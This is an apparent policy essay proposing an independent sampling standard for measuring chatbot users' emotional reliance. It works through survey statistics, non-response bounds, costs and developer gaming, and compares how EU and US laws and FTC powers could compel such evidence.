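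To sample current users, the developer could give the outside body a list of code numbers, one for each account. The outside body would pick numbers at random and the developer would email those accounts, so the developer wouldn't choose whom to invite and the outside body wouldn't learn anyone's name. Unlike a pop-up, email would also reach people who rarely open the app.

A developer could still leave accounts off the list, whether by accident, as Facebook did in its data set for researchers, or on purpose. To check for this, the outside body could open 200 accounts of its own beforehand, without telling the developer which they were, and look for them on the list. If the developer had dropped a random 2% of accounts, the chance of finding all 200 would be less than 2%. This wouldn't catch a developer that dropped only people who talk to the chatbot for six hours a day, unless some of the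 test accounts were used that much.

### Fixing the outcomes

Estimates of emotional reliance on AI depend heavily on the definition. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment was 0.15% of weekly users, which is 180 times smaller. The two studied different populations, but most of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Elon included people who ask a chatbot for advice on important life issues, while OpenAI looked for signs of attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. If definitions could be chosen after seeing the results, critics would be tempted to use the broader one and companies the narrower one.

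Existing questionnaires don't always distinguish benefit from harm. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) tests a scale whose items on "relationship dependency" include "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". A widower who agrees may be describing a benefit, but his answer raises his dependency score. The items in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) are closer to harm, asking whether people find it difficult to use AI less when they want to, and whether they keep using it when it interferes with sleep, work or relationships.

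Psychologists haven't agreed on what the condition is, either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that the studies did not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Researchers therefore have to pick a definition, and the register would prove that they picked it before seeing the answers. The entry should give the exact wording of the questions and say which answers count as a case.

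Some studies have to start without a clear idea of what to look for. One of the researchers behind the 2025 work by OpenAI and MIT described it as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find", according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The register shouldn't discourage this kind of research. Researchers could label a study as exploratory, publish anything they notice, and then register a second study to test whether the findings hold.

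### Publishing results and quotes

A 90-day limit is much shorter than the year American law normally gives drug companies, but it seems feasible for a table of main results, and a fuller paper could follow. In its 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave the outside teams about 60 days to analyse their data and share a first write-up. The register would list overdue studies by name. If a study were abandoned, the developer would have to publish whatever data it had and the reason for stopping. This rule would have covered Meta's 2020 experiment on quitting Facebook.

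AAPOR's code gives pollsters 30 days after a request to provide the counts a reader needs to calculate how many people took part. The sixth clause would require these counts at publication, since the outside body that drew the sample already has them. AAPOR also requires pollsters who use a chatbot to conduct interviews to publish the instructions they gave it. Penn State's researchers complained that they couldn't find the instructions for Anthropic's 80,508 interviews.

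The code binds only AAPOR's members, and AI developers don't need to join. AAPOR accepts in its *Transparency Initiative*, a voluntary scheme for polling organisations, that a firm hired only to collect answers can't control whether its client discloses the methods. Both the developer and the pollster it hires should therefore have a duty to publish the methods.

The closest existing rule on quotes is also in AAPOR's code, which requires researchers who analyse texts to publish their criteria for including or excluding them. For a set of interviews, the researchers could choose 20 transcripts to quote at random, using a number that nobody knows in advance, such as the result of a later lottery draw. If 67% of the transcripts were positive, about 13 of the 20 quotes would be too. Many of the quotes would be dull. The 20 would also have only about a 3% chance of including someone with a harm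 that affects 0.15% of users, so the researchers should draw a second set from the people who reported a harm, and print beside it how many such people there were. If they can't make a quote anonymous, they should replace it with the next one in the random order and report the swap.

### Who pays, and what the developer can cut

A researcher who depends on one company for the next grant has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. No single company could then punish a researcher for an unwelcome result, but companies that controlled the fund together might still avoid researchers who embarrass all of them. It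 would be safer if each developer paid a fee, set several years ahead and based on its number of users, and an outside body chose the researchers.

Anthropic's pilot is the closest precedent for the ninth clause. The company published how much it had removed or rewritten, which was between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed for each team. For Stanford, the 1.9% of clusters affected held 4.28% of the conversations, so a report should give the share of both clusters and conversations. Otherwise a company could remove two or three very large clusters and truthfully report that it had removed a tiny share of clusters.

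Anthropic could also ask for changes on grounds of accuracy and confidentiality, which the ninth clause rules out. A developer that thinks a finding is wrong could send a correction, which the researchers would publish with their reply. "Privacy" also needs a definition, or a developer could use it to withhold any awkward finding. Anthropic's privacy rules for shared data are a good start. Under them, an unflattering finding about a large group isn't a privacy harm, for example that many users ask Claude how to cheat on their partners. On security, the UK AI Security Institute describes a paper by its Canadian counterpart that argues for publishing as much as possible and withholding only sensitive details, such as ways around a model's safeguards.

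### How many people a study needs

Most surveys are far too small to measure a harm that affects 0.15% of users.

| People who answer | Expected cases | Likely range | Highest plausible rate if the survey finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 0 to 4 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 15 | 7 to 23 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 150 | 126 to 174 | 0.003% |

The likely range is roughly the expected number of cases plus or minus twice its square root. For 150 cases, that is plus or minus 24. The last column is three divided by the number of people. If the true rate were 0.3%, a survey of 1,000 people would find no cases 5% of the time, so finding none can't rule out that rate.

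If 0.15% of users had a problem, about 22% of surveys of 1,000 users would find no cases. A developer could then truthfully announce that an independent survey had found no users with the problem. On a product with 800 million weekly users, 0.3% is 2.4 million people.

Researchers need even larger samples to detect a change. If the rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20% in a year, two surveys of 10,000 would find about 15 cases and then about 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two surveys of 100,000 would find about 150 and 200, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time.

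Samples of logs also need to be large enough to catch rare problems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who wrote about transparency reports for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argue that AI companies could measure harmful outputs by analysing only a small sample of interactions. The sample can be a small share of the billions of messages people send, but it must still contain many messages. OpenAI found signs of heightened attachment in only 0.03% of messages, so a sample of 1,000 would usually contain none, and 100,000 would contain about 30.

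Surveying more people doesn't reduce the share of wrong answers. OpenAI compares its own estimates to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.15% of people have a problem, and 1% of the rest report one because they tick the wrong box, misread the question or answer as a joke. A survey of 100,000 people will then record about 1,000 false cases alongside 150 real ones. The published rate would be 1.15%, almost eight times the true rate. Large surveys of rare harms therefore need a second stage, in which trained interviewers speak to the people whose answers suggest a problem.

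### What non-response can hide

Suppose researchers invite 100 people, 60 answer, and 67% of those are positive about AI. That makes about 40 positive people. If the 40 people who didn't answer all felt negative, the true share would be 40%. If they all felt positive, it would be 80%. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't answer, that range is all the survey can show:

lowest possible share = response rate × share among those who answered

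highest possible share = lowest possible share + (1 − response rate)

The range is always as wide as the share of people who didn't answer. About 22% of the workers invited to the Danish chatbot survey replied. With that response rate and the same 67%, the true share could be from 15% to 93%.

These are extreme cases, and the truth is usually nearer the middle, but researchers can narrow the range without guessing. Suppose they invite 10,000 people and 6,000 answer, with 67% positive. They then choose 400 of the other 4,000 at random and follow up with letters, phone calls and larger payments. If 300 of the 400 eventually answer and half of them are positive, the range shrinks from 40–80% to about 55–65%, give or take a couple of points for chance. Following up with these 400 people narrows the range more than sending another 10,000 invitations would.

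The range is of little use for rare harms. If 60% of people answer and 0.15% of them report a problem, the true rate could be as low as 0.09% or, in theory, as high as 40%. To study rare harms, researchers need other information about the people who didn't answer, which the developer has in its logs.

### A yearly study of emotional reliance

In this hypothetical example, three large chatbot developers and one small companion app agree to a yearly study run by a group of universities. All the numbers are invented except the 0.15% and the $2 survey payment.

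In January the universities enter the study in the register. The main measure of harm is the share of users who in the past month found it hard to use a chatbot less and kept using it even when it interfered with sleep, work or relationships. A case counts only if a trained interviewer confirms it by phone. The main measure of benefit is the share who say the chatbot helped them feel less alone. The universities also list one secondary outcome, whether people grieved when a chatbot changed.

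In March each large developer hands over its list of code numbers, and the universities draw a million accounts from each list. The invitations go out in equal weekly batches from April to September, because the date of a survey can affect its results. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users grieved when their AI companion's personality changed. A survey held only in the week after such an update would overstate the usual level of distress, and one held just before it would miss the grief. The universities also survey 20,000 members of the general public, to reach people who have never used a chatbot or have stopped using one.

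Suppose 10% of the invited users answer, which gives 100,000 answers for each developer. If 0.15% of them have the problem, there are 150 real cases. The questionnaire picks up 120 of these and wrongly flags about 1,000 other people. Interviewers phone all of the roughly 1,120 people flagged and confirm the 120 cases. They would have to phone everyone else who answered to find the 30 cases the questionnaire missed, so the universities publish 0.12% as the minimum rate among people who answered.

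With a 10% response rate, the 90% who didn't answer could differ enough from those who did to change the result. So each developer runs the same classifier over the conversations of all million invited accounts and returns only totals. Suppose it flags signs of reliance in 0.25% of the accounts that answered and 0.14% of those that didn't. People with these signs were then more likely to answer, so the survey probably overstated the problem. If confirmed cases followed the same pattern, their rate among all invited users would be about 0.07%.

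The classifier might not have to read what users wrote. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) proposes a method that looks only at the chatbot's replies, and cautions that what it detects isn't evidence of harm to any particular user. The method is good enough here because the universities use it only to compare people who answered with people who didn't.

The report comes out by the end of December, with the same table for every developer showing the number of people invited, the answers, the exclusions, the planned outcomes and the number of cuts. A reader could see that users of one chatbot report the problem twice as often as users of another, but couldn't conclude that the first chatbot causes it. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have turned to it for help with their mental health, and almost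 half of those in severe distress. A chatbot that attracts more distressed people would probably have a higher rate of the problem even if it treated them well. To test whether a chatbot causes the problem, the universities would need an experiment, such as giving a random half of volunteers a version that suggests taking breaks.

The companion app has only 50,000 users, so its survey is smaller. The universities draw 1,000 accounts, use the same questions and handle the paperwork, and 600 people answer after several reminders. If 5% of the app's users have the problem, the survey should find about 30 cases, give or take 10, which is enough to show that the problem is serious. If the rate is 0.15%, the survey will probably find one case or none, and can show only that the rate is low. Pooling the answers from twenty apps of this size could give an estimated rate for the group.

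Exempting small developers altogether would be a mistake, because a companionship app could easily have a higher rate of reliance than a general chatbot with a thousand times as many users.

### Privacy and trade secrets

This scheme gives outsiders less access than Anthropic's pilot did, which matters because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a pollster. The universities see answers that people chose to give, and the developer returns totals from logs it already holds. Users who didn't answer haven't agreed to take part, so the developer should let them opt out of the comparison.

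Totals can still reveal something about individuals. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report hides the last category, a reader can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic paid more attention to such risks than most companies, but the outside specialists who tried to identify its users had only two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, and a determined blackmailer might spend more time and money.

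Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold data. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, accept that figures on where and how much people use AI may reveal opportunities to competitors, but add that publishing some of them could increase competition. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the market is so concentrated that consumers would gain from openness even if individual companies didn't. A rival would also gain little from knowing what share of users struggle to stop using a chatbot.

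The register is more sensitive, because an entry might reveal a feature that the developer hasn't launched. For such an entry, it could show only the developer's name and the date until the feature launched or a year passed, whichever came first.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya's report for Partnership on AI, lists the legal or market scrutiny that could follow disclosure as a barrier, alongside trade secrets. A company that publishes first takes that risk, but if every developer publishes the same table in the same week, none looks bad merely for having measured the problem.

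### Cost

*Bowling with ChatGPT (2026)* paid 300 people $2 each for a survey and $5 each to donate their ChatGPT conversations. At $2 an answer, the 300,000 answers from the three large developers would cost $600,000. If phone interviews cost $100 each, the 20,000 people from the general public cost $50 each, and staff cost $1 million, the whole study would cost about $3 million a year. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford that, though it would be a lot for a university.

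Researchers have run large surveys on this subject before. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England, 2.7% of whom had used chatbots for that purpose. It took a sample of that size to find roughly 650 such users.

The $3 million could turn out to be too low. Some people won't open an email from an AI company for $2. AAPOR's code also now requires pollsters to describe how they screen for answers from bots, and that screening will take more work as AI gets better at filling in forms.

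### Gaming

Developers could comply with the standard and still defeat its purpose. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that more products began listing sesame as an ingredient after American food companies had to declare it as an allergen. Companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. Similarly, a developer might register 300 vague studies to hide the one that mattered. The outside body could reject any entry that doesn't name one main harm and one main benefit.

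A developer might also make its chatbot more careful with lonely users while the survey was running. Anthropic guards against outsiders planting conversations to distort its research partly by announcing the sampling period only afterwards. That wouldn't work here, because the developer sends the invitations and so knows when the survey is running. But the fieldwork lasts six months, and many users would benefit if a developer kept its chatbot careful for half of every year.

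The outside body also has to keep checking. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shen and colleagues report that the agency and the Department of Agriculture both later gave up random testing. Consumers thereby lost their main reason to believe food labels. A standard for AI should therefore require the outside body to set aside part of its budget each year to repeat a few randomly chosen studies from the raw data.

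### Slowness

A report published in December would partly describe models that people no longer use, but the weekly batches would let the universities publish monthly figures. With about 16,700 answers a month from each large developer, the figure for a common outcome, such as feeling less alone, could be accurate to within a percentage point. The universities could also compare answers from before and after a new model's release, much as METR did in Anthropic's pilot, where the company chose a sampling period that included a release.

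Rare harms can't be measured reliably every month. Each month would yield about 25 real cases, give or take 10, so the monthly figures would reveal only a drastic change, such as a doubling. But emotional reliance probably takes months to develop and may outlast several models, so a yearly figure suits it better than it would suit the rate of wrong answers about tax, for example.

### Disclosure that changes nothing

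The most serious objection is that developers might comply fully without anything improving. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in laws that require AI companies to describe their training data. The laws ask for information that can't serve their stated purpose, nobody enforces them properly, and the information rarely changes what companies or customers do. To illustrate the third gap, they cite American home loans, which come with 50 different disclosure forms that overwhelm borrowers and don't curb predatory lending.

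Shen and colleagues' paper is an argument about training data, not an experiment, and a survey of harm differs from a form that nobody reads. Few ChatGPT users would read the table in December, but the paper recommends writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits, who can explain them to everyone else. A school choosing between two chatbots for its pupils could also use a figure that both developers had to measure in the same way. Today it would have to compare OpenAI's definition of reliance with another developer's.

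The evidence from AI companies is less encouraging about voluntary schemes. The average score in Wan and colleagues' transparency index rose by 21 points in 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to prepare reports, but most of that gain was gone a year later. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, though changes to the index may explain part of the decline. A developer that joined the yearly study by choice could leave after its first bad result, so the register should show which developers have left and when.

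The standard could also include a test of whether the sampling is worth the money. After three yearly reports, the outside body would publish a list of decisions made using them, such as a change to a product, a school's choice of chatbot or a regulator's investigation. If the list were empty, the $3 million a year would be better spent on experiments on making chatbots less harmful.

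## Which authorities could require independent evidence now?

AI developers can't opt out of a law or a subpoena the way they can leave a voluntary scheme. Several laws in the European Union and the United States now require them to disclose information. The newest American laws mostly concern catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon. Fewer rules cover everyday effects, such as loneliness or bad medical advice.

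### American laws about catastrophes

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which the law firm Alston & Bird says closely tracks California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to companies that train frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and are strictest for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law would usually cover a companion app that runs on another company's model.

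Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* defines a catastrophic risk as one where a model is likely enough to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

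If a chatbot persuaded 5,000 people to stop taking a prescribed medicine and 200 of them died over the following year, the developer probably wouldn't have to report any of the deaths under the RAISE Act. That is four times the number of deaths in the definition, but they would come from separate conversations, and the chatbot wouldn't have built a weapon, committed a crime or escaped.

New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish its intended uses, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*). They don't have to publish anything about how people use the model after release.

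Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) exempts New York's reports from the state's freedom of information law. From 2028, a new state office will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised totals, which researchers couldn't use to compare developers.

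*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) lets the office add reporting requirements that fit the law's purpose. The office might try to require a yearly count of users in crisis, but a developer could reasonably object that the law is about catastrophes. The state's attorney general, who set up an AI enforcement unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*), can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, so the federal government might contest this one.

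### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Shen and colleagues point out that outsiders can hardly verify such a summary by studying the finished model. Even an accurate summary would not show how the model affects its users.

The Act requires more of companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act defines a serious incident much more broadly than New York does, because it includes the death of one person, or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. A suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot could count. But the company would report the death only if it learned of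 it and accepted that its model may have contributed, and the report would go to the regulator rather than the public.

A voluntary 2025 code of practice sets out how companies can comply. It singles out four risks for assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to everyday social impact, but this category seems to cover campaigns aimed at large populations or powerful people. It would be hard to apply to someone who sees less of his friends because he talks to a chatbot every evening.

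Narayanan and Kapoor complained in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the draft Act had about a dozen transparency measures for these models and none about usage. The final Act doesn't require a public usage report either. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from model makers and fine them, so it could ask for usage figures if it thought a systemic risk was involved.

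### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which makes it subject to the strictest duties under the Digital Services Act. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to start complying. It will have to assess and reduce risks that include negative effects on minors and on users' physical and mental well-being. The Digital Services Act is the only law described here that requires regular outside audits of a general chatbot's everyday effects on adults.

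It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. But someone who tells ChatGPT that he feels worthless probably isn't searching the web. The Commission's designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not the messaging service, and OpenAI could similarly argue that ChatGPT's designation excludes ordinary chats.

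Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including them, because the Act requires a company to assess both its service and related systems. If the Commission agrees, vetted researchers could ask for data on emotional reliance. Otherwise, they could still study which news sites ChatGPT cites, though that matters far less to lonely users.

Researchers without vetted status will have a right only to data that is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface, which excludes most chats. Nobody had received data through the vetted access system by May, but it seems to have made a little progress since. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using it to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

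### California's chatbot laws

California has two laws on companion chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines them as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT could well meet this definition, though OpenAI might dispute that.

From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and which protocols they follow when a user mentions suicide. The office must post the data online. This would be a rare legal requirement for chatbot companies to disclose a number about their users' distress, but the number of referrals is the wrong one to collect.

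Suppose two apps each have 2,000 users a year who mention suicide once. The first app's software detects 1,800 of them and the second's detects 600. The second app will report a third as many referrals and look safer, although it missed 1,400 people. The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, which may narrow the gap. But the report may contain only the items the law lists, so an operator can't include its number of users.

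An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. It would also have required regular audits by an independent third party. Legislators dropped the audits and both counts.

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119 in September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law is named after Adam Raine and that OpenAI supported it. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to minors before it releases a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and summarise any evaluations it did of the harms the law covers. It must also submit to independent child safety audits, and the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury.

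The public won't see those audits. According to summaries published by CalMatters (2026), the attorney general can obtain an audit report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential. Earlier versions of the bill required auditors to send every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary from 2028. According to another California Legislature analysis, one draft would also have let qualified researchers study anonymised audit data, but the summary of the final law doesn't mention this.

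There are decent arguments for confidentiality. An auditor may write more frankly if a rival can't read the report, and a description of how teenagers got round a safeguard could help others do the same. But the annual summary could have left those details out, so it is hard to see why the legislature dropped the summary too.

New York passed its own chatbot law for minors in October. It bans a list of unsafe features. The ban may protect children better than any report would, but no one will learn from it how many were harmed.

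### Getting the company's own file

A developer chooses what to include in a voluntary report and risks no penalty for leaving studies out. An authority with the right powers can order it to list every study it has begun, including unpublished ones, and can penalize it for omissions.

Under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to answer questions in writing without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Anthropic or the maker of Replika. MLex's *US FTC begins probe of AI-powered chatbots under wide-ranging 6(b) authority* (2025) says the agency wanted to know how the companies measure, test and monitor the negative effects of chatbots on children and teenagers.

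Nearly fifteen months later, the FTC does not appear to have published a report on the answers, and it may not. When it sent orders to five companies in January 2024 about investments in AI, it said it wanted "a better internal understanding" of these deals, but it published a staff report about a year later (FTC (2025)). It may still do the same for chatbots. Until then, the FTC may hold the best collection of companies' research on teenagers and chatbots, and nobody outside the agency can read it.

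The FTC can also investigate particular companies for unfair or deceptive conduct. It reportedly subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). An earlier demand to OpenAI was closer to social impact because it included any research on how well consumers understood the company's products, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms*. State attorneys general have similar powers, and a coalition of them asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of topics in June 2026 (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026)).

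If a judge lets a private lawsuit go ahead, each side can demand relevant documents from the other in a stage called discovery. Judges often allow companies to keep these documents confidential, so the public mostly learns of them when a lawyer quotes them in a filing. Meta's 2020 experiment on quitting Facebook became public this way about five years later.

Whether a law lets people sue therefore affects how much evidence comes out. Users can sue under SB 243, and harmed children can sue under SB 1119. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act creates no such right. Lawsuits in California could easily reveal more about companion chatbots than the state's annual count of referrals.

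Committees of the US Congress can subpoena a company's records, question its executives under oath, and publish what they receive. They choose what to publish, often for political reasons.

Even a company's complete file contains only what it chose to measure, usually about its current users. A company that expects a subpoena may decide not to run a study that could embarrass it, or may keep the result out of writing. Legal demands are useful for finding out what a company knew, but much less useful for learning about people it never studied.

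### The routes compared

| Route | What an authority or claimant can demand | From whom | Do outsiders see it? | Is the sample independent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Training-data summary, risk assessments, incident reports | Makers of general-purpose models, with most duties on the largest | The training summary | No |
| Digital Services Act | Risk assessments, audits, data for researchers | OpenAI, for ChatGPT's search function at least, from January 2027 | Published reports, and data for approved researchers | Possibly, if a researcher's request specifies the sample |
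| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports | Frontier developers | Frameworks and model reports, but only totals for incidents | No |
| SB 243 | Number of crisis referrals, protocols | Companion chatbot operators | Yes, from 2027 | No |
| SB 1119 | Risk assessments and audits concerning minors | Companion chatbot operators | No | No, although the auditor is |
| FTC orders and subpoenas | Internal documents, written answers | Companies the FTC names | Only if the FTC publishes | No |
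| Lawsuits | Documents relevant to the case | The company being sued | What appears in filings or at trial | No |

### What no present rule supplies

Existing law partly covers a few of the nine clauses in the standard for independent sampling. New York lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years. This is close to the standard's limit on cuts, except that New York accepts trade secrets as a reason. In the EU, a vetted researcher can choose the question and could perhaps request data on a random sample of accounts.

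No current rule requires a developer to register a study of its users before starting it, or to publish the results of a study it abandoned. The FTC could demand a list of such studies, but only after the fact, and it wouldn't have to share the list. No rule requires studies to include people who gave up on a chatbot or never used one, either. Regulators would find this gap hard to close with their current powers, which mostly apply to companies, because companies have little information about people who aren't their customers.

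The laws also focus on harm. Under SB 243, chatbot operators will report how often they referred people to a crisis line, but nobody has to find out whether the chatbots helped users feel less alone. A state that wanted to weigh that benefit against the harm would still depend on the companies' own surveys. No law requires a developer that quotes its users or cites a survey to say how many people it invited, how many answered or how it chose the quotes.

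California could fix one of these problems at little expense because it already has an annual report, an office to receive it and a website to post it on. If the legislature restored the two counts it dropped from SB 243 and added the number of users, readers could at least calculate rates. The figures would still come from the operators' own software, so the state would also need someone independent to check a random sample of the conversations.
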